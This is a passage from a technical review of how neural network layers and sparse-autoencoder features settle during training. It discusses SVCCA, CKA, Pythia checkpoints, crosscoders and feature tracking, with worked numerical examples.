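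Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, tracked the order with a score they called singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It starts from the same two activation matrices as linear CKA. For each layer, one finds the principal components and keeps the largest ones until they explain 99% of the variance. One then looks for a weighted sum of the first layer's components and a weighted sum of the second layer's components that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. The search continues with a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until one layer has no components left. The score is the average correlation over the *m* pairs:

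$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i$$

SVCCA counts every pair equally, however little variance it explains. In the earlier example with four images, layer B, which separates only bright from dark, scored 0.24 against layer A with linear CKA. Its SVCCA score is 1 because layer A contains the same distinction. One dominant component therefore affects the SVCCA score much less than it affects linear CKA, unless it explains 99% of the variance by itself. Many small components together can affect the SVCCA score a lot.

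Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers closer to the input approached their final representations first, except for the very top layers. The researchers saw the same order in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

The last layer may be an exception because it has to match the labels, so any two accurate checkpoints will have similar outputs. Suppose the output is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other nine, and two checkpoints predict the same class for 90% of images. If the classes are equally common and the disagreements are spread evenly, the SVCCA score is about 0.89, regardless of the layers below.

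Raghu and colleagues used this order to save computation. Training normally computes gradients for every layer at every step, working backwards from the output. In freeze training, they stopped updating the layers one after another, starting at the input. In a network with ten layers, the first would freeze after 10% of training, the second after 20%, and so on. If the layers all need the same amount of computation, this saves 45% of the work on gradients. In the ResNet, they froze whole residual units on the same kind of schedule. Averaged over ten runs, networks trained this way also classified new images somewhat better than networks trained normally.

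Successful freezing is only indirect evidence that the early layers had settled. The layers above a frozen layer keep training, so they can adapt to whatever representation it has. Success means that the layer's state was good enough when it was frozen, but the layer might still have changed if it had kept training.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a network's early layers with their weights from an early, middle or late stage of training, then retrained the other layers. Weights from the early stage led to a smoother loss surface under perturbations, which usually goes with greater robustness. Weights from later stages led to a much steeper surface, and retraining the other layers did not undo the difference.

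### Why would the early layers be first?

Part of this order may arise because each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A change in an early layer therefore changes the representations in later layers, unless their weights compensate. This makes it hard for a later layer to settle before an earlier one, but it doesn't explain why the early layers settle quickly.

In *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) call the tendency of early layers to converge faster "layer convergence bias" and attribute it to the shape of the loss. They found that the loss has flatter minima with respect to the weights of early layers. The gradients for those weights are more stable, so each one is a better guide to the next steps.

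A flatter layer learns faster than the others only if their steps overshoot or noise makes their gradients unreliable. In the bowl-shaped valley described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, a step leaves 90% of the distance to the bottom if the curvature is 1 but only 50% if it is 15. At a curvature of 19, the step overshoots so far that the weights end up 90% as far away on the other side.

Chen and colleagues also found that early layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, which vary slowly as the input changes, while later layers usually learn the high-frequency parts. This fits other evidence that networks learn low frequencies first.

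In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) mention two explanations for why early layers might stop changing. Gradients may become too small to change these layers once the loss is low, or the layers may stay close to their initial weights while later layers move further away. They note that some of these explanations contradict each other. An early layer might stop changing because it has reached its best state, or because the gradients are too small to change it.

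Similarity to the final model can't distinguish these cases, and a layer that never changed would score 1 from the start. The starting point can therefore make an early layer look fast. One remedy is to measure how much of the initial gap a layer has closed:

$$\text{progress}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(X^t,X^T)-\mathrm{CKA}(X^0,X^T)}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(X^0,X^T)}$$

If a first layer's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and a later layer's rises from 0.1 to 0.55, each has closed half of its gap to 1, although the raw scores make the later layer look far behind.

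A starting score of 0.8 is realistic. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, note that Kornblith and colleagues found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of a trained and an untrained convolutional network. In Sharon and Dar's own experiments, the score could be close to 1.

Sharon and Dar trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, continuing long after it had learned to classify its training images almost perfectly. They used Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs. The first layer stayed fairly similar to its initial state throughout. Once the network fitted its training data, this layer was more similar to its random initial state than to its state at the epochs with low test error. In such a layer, similarity to the final model could start high,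 fall, and rise again.

The return towards the random state occurred only in convolutional networks that were wide enough and trained with Adam. It disappeared when Sharon and Dar changed a setting that effectively turned off Adam's scaling of the gradients, and it did not occur with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no such scaling.

They also compared linear probes trained on the first layer at different epochs. They took 500 planes in image space, each passing through three training images, and counted how often two probes gave the same class to points on these planes. By this measure, the layer changed more than its CKA scores suggested. Its resemblance to a random layer was also temporary, and the two could differ again at the end of training.

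The shrinking-gradient explanation is weaker for networks with normalization layers, where the relevant quantity is the relative step size discussed earlier, often called the effective learning rate. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) models how weights and gradients evolve and proves that, under this model, training at any constant learning rate evens out the layers' effective learning rates, even if their gradients differ greatly at first. Uneven gradients could still affect which layers learn first, but their influence should fade.

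In transformers, the shape of the loss may depend on the type of component as well as the layer's position. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* reports that sharpness differs clearly between embedding, normalization, attention and feed-forward components, and that these differences appear early in training and persist. Most of these component types occur at every depth, so these differences alone would not make the early layers settle first.

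### The order in language models

Diehl Martinez and colleagues wanted to understand why small language models often get worse late in training. They measured the order in which layers reach their final form in five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it:

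$$x'=x+\mathrm{Attention}(x),\qquad x_{\text{next}}=x'+\mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Each adds an update to a running total, *x*. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each update with the same update at the last checkpoint. They did not compare *x* itself, which also contains everything earlier layers have added.

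At every model size, updates in earlier layers approached their final state faster than updates in later layers. Larger models were also faster on average, because more of their later layers converged early. After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an average CKA of 0.8 for its MLP updates and 0.7 for its attention updates. The two smallest models averaged about 0.5, and many of their layers reached their final state only near the end.

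The researchers describe nearly all layers of the larger models as having stabilised within this first 20%, but a layer with a score of 0.7 to 0.8 can still change considerably. If a single component carried all the variance, the angle between its current and final lists of values would still be 27 to 33 degrees. At a score of 0.5, the angle would be 45 degrees.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues then looked for a connection with effective rank, which measures how evenly a weight matrix uses its available directions. A matrix's singular values say how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

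$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single non-zero one gives 1. Four values with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the total give about 2.6. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers divided the effective rank by the number of dimensions in the layer's intermediate representation. This ratio stabilised early in the larger models but kept falling in the smaller ones, especially in later layers.

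The researchers gave each layer a yes-or-no label for early convergence, using the threshold of 0.45 described earlier, and another for high effective rank. The table shows the Matthews correlation between the two labels, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated effective rank for both the weights that write each update and the gradients of those weights.

| Rank calculated for | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
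|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Attention gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| MLP weights | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| MLP gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The perfect correlations in the smallest model are based on only six layers. If the first three layers converged early and had high effective rank, and the last three did neither, the correlation would be 1. If the fourth layer also converged early but had low effective rank, the correlation would drop to 0.71. Depth could also explain the correlation, since later layers tend to converge more slowly and lose rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues say the relationship is purely correlational, and that testing for causation would require raising a layer's effective rank and seeing whether the layer converges faster.

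### Features that move between layers

Järve and colleagues asked instead whether a vision transformer's individual features stay in the same layers during training. They trained a small 12-layer model for 300 epochs, once on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and once on Mixed 10, a smaller dataset with ten broad classes. In each layer they examined only the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the image patches and is used for the network's prediction.

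They trained a separate SAE with 960 features for each layer and checkpoint they examined. To follow a feature, they recorded how strongly each test image activated it, then looked for the same pattern at other layers and checkpoints in two ways. They applied the original SAE there to see whether the same images still activated the feature most, and they searched the SAE trained there for the feature with the most similar pattern. They used the higher of the two rank correlations as the similarity score and mapped the layers and checkpoints where each feature was detectable.

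Järve and colleagues used these maps to calculate each feature's average layer near the beginning and end of its active period. They counted a feature as migrating if it was concentrated in a few layers and its average shifted by more than one layer. At most about 4% of features at any starting layer and epoch migrated towards later layers. Movement towards earlier layers was much more common, mainly in the first part of training. The average shift was about 2.5 layers where this movement was strongest.

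Features in the later layers became stable first. Those in the early layers followed, but a smaller share of them ever became stable. A feature counted as stable if it was concentrated in a few layers, its average position shifted by less than half a layer, and at least 70% of its weighted presence was within one layer of its main position.

Järve and colleagues also found that features lasted longest in some early layers, where they persisted for much of training even though they did not stay in a narrow range of layers. In the middle and later layers, features from early in training tended to disappear soon. The early layers were therefore less stable only in where their features appeared.

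### Can both results be right?

The different definitions of stability explain at least part of the disagreement. A feature equally detectable in four or more of the 12 layers counts as spread out, so it can't count as stable. The residual stream can carry a feature from an early layer through all the later ones, so early features are more likely to fail this test even if they never change. Järve and colleagues found most of the spread-out features in the earlier layers.

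A feature can also be measured as migrating without leaving its original layers. Suppose it is detectable at first only in layers 10 and 11, and later in layers 7 to 11. Its average layer moves from 10.5 to 9.

A layer can also gain a feature with little effect on its CKA score. If a layer has nine uncorrelated features of equal variance and a tenth is added, the CKA between the old and new representations is 9/√(9 × 10), or about 0.95. The Pythia study would count such a layer as settled, even though a map of the tenth feature would show that the layer had changed.

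The choice of tokens may also matter. The class token starts out identical for every image and has little chance to gather information in the first layers. Most of what those layers compute is in the image-patch tokens, which Järve and colleagues did not examine.

Another possible cause is the learning rate. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a coefficient of 0.75. This usually means that each layer's rate is 0.75 times that of the next layer, so the first of 12 layers trains at about 4% of the last layer's rate. The early layers could then still be developing after the later ones had settled. But a very low rate could also keep the early layers close to their random starting state, so the effect is hard to predict without a second run with one rate for all layers.

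Training different layers at different learning rates is fairly common. In *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026) gave the last layer a higher rate than the rest of the network so that it could adapt quickly to a slowly changing representation. Their networks did at least as well as networks trained at a single rate. *One LR Doesn’t Fit All* reports that adjusting the rate of each layer made language-model training up to 1.5 times as fast. If such choices change which layers settle first, the order is partly a result of the training method.

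Architecture also matters, according to Sharon and Dar, who applied the same measurements to a ResNet and a vision transformer. The transformer's layers changed at the same times, but the ResNet's did not. In the transformer's fourth through twelfth layers, representations stayed relatively stable for long periods, with quicker changes in between. Sharon and Dar attribute this synchrony to the strong effect of the transformer's shortcuts.

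But Pythia models are transformers too, and their early layers settled faster. The two studies measured different parts of the network. Sharon and Dar measured each layer's output, which includes the updates from all the layers before it, so a change in an early update carries over into every later output. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the updates separately, which makes differences between layers easier to see.

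The length of training could change the order again. Sharon and Dar divide training into three phases. The network first learns general patterns, then memorizes unusual or mislabelled images, and finally continues to change after fitting its training data almost perfectly. A layer that seems settled at the end of one phase may change in the next. They placed the boundary between the first two phases partly by looking at the CKA plots, so it is weak evidence that this boundary matches changes in the representations. They placed the start of the third phase where the training error fell below 0.1%, which is more independent of the plots. Järve and colleagues did not prolong training in this way, and say they can neither confirm nor refute Sharon and Dar's results on prolonged training.

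The data may matter too. Features that moved towards earlier layers came mostly from early layers on ImageNet-1k but from later layers on Mixed 10. Järve and colleagues say that finding out whether their patterns are general will require more seeds, architectures and optimizers.

Two tests would distinguish between most of these explanations. The first is to compute each layer's CKA with the final model on the existing vision-transformer checkpoints, which would show whether the early layers also look slow by that measure. The second is to retrain the transformer at a single learning rate and repeat the feature analysis, which would show how much of the pattern depends on the uneven rates.

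### When the answers improve but the representation stays the same

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models were given only arbitrary identification numbers and the correct answers, not the cities' coordinates, so they had to infer the positions from many examples. They kept becoming more accurate after their representations looked fixed.

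In a model trained on angles, the loss first plateaued while the representations of nearby cities moved closer together. A map-like structure then formed as the loss fell. A linear probe became better at reading the coordinates from the model's activations slightly before the model became more accurate. After about 15% of training, the map hardly changed.

A low learning rate probably doesn't explain why the structure stopped changing. The runs lasted about 328,000 steps, and the learning rate decreased linearly after a short warm-up. If it reached zero at the end of training, it was still at about 85% of its peak when the structure stopped changing.

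The evidence is plots of the largest principal components at six checkpoints, for three of the seven tasks. Smaller components could have kept changing without appearing in these plots. The main analyses used only the fifth of the model's six layers, so they give little information about which layer settled first.

Accuracy may have kept rising because the model was still learning to calculate angles from the cities' positions after its representation of those positions had settled. The choice of tokens suggests this possibility, since the plots show activations at the end of a city's identification number and at the punctuation mark after it, while the model gives its answer later, after an equals sign. The inputs to the calculation would then have settled before its result, similar to the order in Raghu and colleagues' networks, but the study did not test this explanation.

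Structures other than the early one could also support accurate answers. Models trained on distances arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, those trained on angles formed a surface, and those trained on compass directions formed separate clusters. Even models trained on the same task from different seeds could have quite different representations. Despite these differences, models trained on a single task reached high accuracy for six of the seven tasks. Training on two or three tasks at once made the representations more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even between models that had no tasks in common.

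## Do individual features settle when the overall geometry does?

Some features settle well before a layer's geometry does, and others appear long after training has begun. In two small Pythia models, the set of inputs that activated each of about 50 long-lived features had largely stopped changing by step 1,000 of 143,000, but the features' directions kept changing for most of training. These results depend on the tools, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a single checkpoint, and researchers have to decide when features at two checkpoints count as the same one.

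### Three ways to follow a feature

The numbering of features in an SAE is arbitrary, like the numbering of neurons in a network. If researchers train a new SAE from scratch at each checkpoint, feature 300 in one SAE is usually unrelated to feature 300 in another.

Xu and colleagues avoided this with SAE-Track, which starts each checkpoint's SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Activations change little between nearby checkpoints, so a little training is enough to adapt the SAE, and most features can keep their numbers. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million.

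A feature can keep its index in the SAE while its meaning changes, though. One feature for the word "firm" fired on both senses at first, but by the end of training its strongest activations all came from texts about companies. Features can also merge early in training, and some checkpoints may be too far apart for the SAE to track features between them. Early features might also fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones, so Xu and colleagues repeated the tracking backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and saw the same overall development.

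A crosscoder fits one dictionary to many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fed the same tokens to 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model and combined the 32 activation vectors for each token into one list of feature activations:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,a^{t}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{t}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^{t}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

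Here *a*<sup>t</sup>(*x*) is the activation vector at checkpoint *t*, and *σ* sets weak feature activations to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a feature has one firing pattern but 32 directions. The length of each direction indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, because training penalizes length that doesn't improve the reconstruction. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes to detect from a checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

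Because each feature's firing pattern is shared across checkpoints, the crosscoder has to ignore a gradual change in which tokens a feature responds to, or represent it as several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that all fired on long repeated passages, each during a different stretch of training. In dictionaries of every size they tried, almost exactly one such feature was present at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries divided the same concept into more successive features. When one feature seems to replace another, it may therefore be a single feature changing slightly. Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare, and found them mostly among features that fire often.

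The third method trains separate SAEs and then matches their features. The vision-transformer study of feature migration also used a version of it. Stecher and colleagues recorded how strongly each feature fired on the same 20,000 tokens, then paired the features of consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation. They kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. This allows both a feature's firing pattern and its direction to change. But two patterns with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance, so a feature could drift a long way over several matches. A feature without a match counts as dead, even if the network still has it.

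### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which fire mainly on one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on related tokens such as those about user authentication. To see when each kind forms, they took the 25 tokens in context that most activated a feature at the final checkpoint. They then measured how similar the network's activations for these tokens were at earlier checkpoints, relative to the similarity among activations for randomly chosen tokens.

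Token-level features scored high from the start. A network with random weights already gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of a word, because each occurrence enters the network as the same vector. Concept-level features started lower and rose gradually.

The researchers also compared each feature's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The cosine similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then levelled off near 1. They counted a feature as formed once it had the meaning it would keep until the end. Many features kept changing direction after they formed, and the directions fully stabilized only late in training. The results were broadly similar in Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

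Xu and colleagues judged a feature's meaning by reading the contexts that activated it most, so they could have missed changes in its weaker activations. Some of the drift may also come from repeatedly training the SAE. Continuing to train an SAE on a single checkpoint would show how far its directions move when the network stays the same.

Even real drift in a feature's direction does not imply that the layer's geometry is changing. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and between two checkpoints training rotates all its activations by 90 degrees and adjusts the next layer to match. A feature with direction (1, 0) now has direction (0, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0. But the rotation preserves the angles between features, and every feature can still fire on the same inputs. Linear CKA is unaffected by rotations, so it stays at 1. Xu and colleagues compared each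 feature only with its own final direction, which cannot distinguish a shared rotation from features moving relative to one another.

### When features emerge, persist and vanish

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features belonged to one of two groups. Initialization features existed in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points.

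| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Initialization features are present |
| About 1,000 | Most emergent features begin to form |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | Features that respond to the preceding token appear |
| Mostly 10,000 to 100,000 | Features that help continue a repeated sequence, or that respond to a particular context, appear |

Features that emerged later also tended to be more complex, but the relationship was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the correlation between its ratings and when the features peaked was 0.31.

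Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. The loss fell quickly in this period, although few emergent features had formed.

Most emergent features lasted once they formed. A feature counted as present when the length of its direction exceeded a fixed threshold, and most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000 is 66%, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

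The directions of emergent features after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to their directions before it, and they turned more slowly from then on. The sharp turn is hard to interpret because these features barely existed before step 1,000, so their early direction vectors were very short and may have been mostly noise. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence of drift, and it agrees with Xu and colleagues' results.

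Emergent features also rose from about step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M models with other seeds and in a GPT-2 model. Using only 16 checkpoints, or a different collection of text, hardly changed the result. But in the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features existed from initialization, so the timing in the middle layers does not apply to every layer.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when features matter for subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The octopi". They used three models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much removing a feature would weaken the preference for the correct verb form at each of three checkpoints, then divided the size of each effect by the sum of all three.

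For Pythia-1B, the main comparison used checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. If the last is step 143,000, each step covers 2 million tokens, and the first two are at about steps 500 and 2,000. The table shows how four features' effects were divided among the checkpoints.

| Feature responds to | Step 500 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
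| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Early features often responded to particular word parts, while later ones responded to grammatical categories. The model was about equally accurate at steps 2,000 and 143,000, but the features behind its answers had partly changed. Most of the important features were shared between the two checkpoints, though many others mattered at only one. A few, like the one for "man", mattered early and late but hardly at all in between.

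OLMo and BLOOM also kept changing after their accuracy had levelled off. At first BLOOM often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages, and some of these later merged. Its most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped considerably more after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion.

A feature that vanishes in this study has stopped mattering for subject–verb agreement, but the model may still use it elsewhere. The dates are also coarse, since a Pythia feature found only at the last checkpoint could have appeared at any point in almost the last 99% of training, after step 2,000. The crosscoder was least accurate at the final checkpoint. Replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at step 500 but by 0.54 at the end, so some late features may be missing.

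### Early firing patterns, late directions

Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M. They used step 0 and six later checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They call a feature a persistent carrier if it has a stable chain of matches across at least four of the six later checkpoints, and they found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

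By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were already present. The smaller model still predicted text poorly at that point. Its loss was above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. (An increase of one nat means that the model gives the correct token, on average, about 2.7 times less probability.)

At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but the carriers' decoder directions were still close to random relative to their final directions. The decoder directions approached their final ones over the rest of training. The layers of Pythia-160M also settled later, judging by Diehl Martinez and colleagues' CKA scores.

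The firing patterns are stable early partly because of how Stecher and colleagues chose the features. They classed a feature as a carrier because its firing pattern matched from one checkpoint to the next. They also tried a stricter definition, which required a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, and found that 100% of the remaining carriers existed at step 1,000. That result was guaranteed, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints. The late change in direction is more informative, because the matching did not use direction.

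To test whether this change matters, the researchers put the carriers' step-1,000 decoder directions back into the final SAEs and ran the final model on the reconstructions. Compared with the unaltered SAEs, this raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M. Removing the carriers raised it slightly less, by 0.90 and 0.52 nats.

It makes sense that an old direction would be no better than none. If a feature should add a vector of length 1, leaving it out causes an error of length 1, while adding a vector of the same length at a right angle to the correct one causes an error of about 1.41. The test shows that the final model depends on the final directions, but the old directions may still have worked well at step 1,000, when the layers that used them had different weights.

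Restoring the old encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, increased the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. The final network evidently needs different encoder weights to produce nearly the same firing patterns, as we would expect if the activations had rotated.

### Can one predict which features will last?

Stecher and colleagues tried to identify the future carriers from their firing patterns at step 1,000. A simple statistical model, which relied mainly on how broadly a feature fires, reached an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means the model ranks a random future carrier above a random other feature 80% of the time.

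Carriers are rare, which limits how useful this prediction is. Only 37 of the 3,198 features active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 were future carriers. Of the 37 features that the predictive model ranked highest, four became carriers, a precision of 10.8%, or about nine times better than guessing. The top 370 features included about 17 of the carriers, which could help narrow a search.

The predictor also had reported AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 on Pythia-160M layers left out of its training. The results include a score for layer 11, which has no carriers, so it is unclear what that score measures.

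Layer 11 lacks carriers because it changed late in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its active features fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving and showed no sign of the change. The effective rank of the layer's activations, which doesn't depend on an SAE, also fell, from 84 to 28. An SAE trained on ten times as much data found 38 active features in the final layer instead of 37. The drop in active features therefore reflects a real change in the network.

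### The features that carry the load

To measure how much the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them from all four layers at once, then repeated the test with two comparison groups of about the same size. They had arranged features in a hierarchy, placing a feature near the top if its firing pattern contained those of many narrower features. One comparison group consisted of features from the same level as the carriers that had not persisted, and the other consisted of features from the bottom. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

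| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same level, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Persistence made a clear difference in the larger model. In the smaller one, the intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably.

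In Pythia-160M, nearly all the effect of removing carriers came from ones that are hard to interpret. Of the 51 carriers, 19 respond mainly to byte-boundary tokens, such as fragments of Chinese characters that the tokenizer split into bytes, or to similar noise. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and connectives such as "however", raised it by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

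Stecher and colleagues argue that this answers the objection that the carriers only reflect tokenization, since the readable ones also persist. They do, but without the byte-boundary features, no measurable load remains to be explained.

The byte-boundary features may also help explain why the firing patterns settle so early. A fragment of a character is already distinct in the input, so even a random network can respond to it differently from other tokens. About a third of the carriers were weakly active before training began. These resemble the token-level features that Xu and colleagues found at initialization. The early stability of such features is poor evidence that a network's abstract concepts are also fixed by step 1,000, especially since Ge and colleagues saw more complex features form much later.

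### Would another SAE find the same features?

Two SAEs can differ even when the network has not changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the fully trained Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B.

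If the two SAEs had come from different checkpoints, 58% of the features might have seemed to appear or vanish. SAEs with larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, the type Stecher and colleagues used. SAEs trained longer overlapped more.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared feature. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found reproducible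 features.

Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or 256,000 activation vectors, about a twentieth of the smallest amount Ghosh and colleagues used. (Their appendix gives a lower figure, 128,000 tokens.) The dictionary for Pythia-160M had 49,152 entries, so the average feature fired only about 170 times during training. When they repeated the analysis with other seeds and more data, the number of carriers changed by at most 12%. The similar counts suggest that the size of the group is stable, but they don't show that it contained the same features each time.

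Noise from the SAEs probably makes the directions look less stable than they are, but it is less likely to explain why they grew steadily more similar to the final directions, since the researchers used the same amount of data at every checkpoint. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and matching their features by firing pattern would show how similar the directions could be at best, much as Wilam's repeated measurements did for neurons.

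Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionaries were different, and a match here required only similar decoder directions. Features that almost never reappeared tended to fire rarely, often on particular strings of letters. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of these features as stable ones.

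These unstable features also lay in much the same subspace from one SAE to the next. Suppose one SAE's three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space. Another SAE might include a direction midway between all three axes, with a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each. At a threshold of 0.7, that direction would count as a new feature, even though both SAEs describe the same space. So when a feature disappears between checkpoints, it would help to check whether its subspace has disappeared too.

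A change in the features may also have little effect on what the network does. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, decomposed activations at successive checkpoints, kept only part of each decomposition and fed the result back into the model. Across seven models, they needed substantially less of the decomposition to preserve the model's predictions than to preserve its activations.

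### Neurons and principal components

Individual neurons and principal components are simpler to track, since neither requires an SAE. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) compared the two in ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet. They calculated the principal components of the finished network and projected the activations from every epoch onto them. The largest components were almost fully developed after one epoch. Smaller ones developed gradually, some only in the final epochs. Individual neurons did not divide into early and late ones in this way.

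Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components are the natural unit for studying how visual networks learn. If each neuron mixes many components, it would combine early and late development, which would explain the neurons' lack of order. SAE features have a similar advantage over neurons, but they have no obvious ranking by size.

This result seems to contradict the finding for ResNets with blocks, where the largest component was among the last to settle. One likely reason is the amount of data. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so one epoch contains about as many images as 26 epochs on CIFAR-10. Large training sets also make blocks less likely. Without a few dominant images, the largest component may reflect differences that are useful throughout training. Chen and Bonner did not report whether their networks had blocks.

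### Why the image networks and language models can differ

In the large ResNets that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the images behind a layer's first principal component kept changing until late in training. In Pythia, the tokens behind the persistent carriers were nearly fixed by step 1,000. These findings are compatible because the first principal component is whichever direction has the most variance at a given checkpoint, so it can come to reflect a different feature even if no feature changes what it responds to.

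For example, suppose a ResNet has one feature for blue backgrounds and another for white ones, with directions at right angles. Each fires on its own 100 of 10,000 images throughout training. At an early checkpoint, the blue feature has a strength of 100 and the white one a strength of 30. Later the strengths are reversed. Both firing patterns correlate perfectly with their earlier selves, since correlation ignores a change in scale. But the variances change from about 100 and 9 to about 9 and 100, so the first component now comes from the images with white backgrounds. If nothing else contributes, the CKA between the checkpoints is only

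$$\frac{100\times 9+9\times 100}{100^2+9^2}\approx 0.18$$

A feature that grew and shrank this way could explain why one image's large activations in ResNet-164 appeared and disappeared more than once. But Nguyen and colleagues did not train SAEs, so we don't know whether their ResNets had stable features for background colours. The network could also have formed new features or changed which images activated the existing ones.

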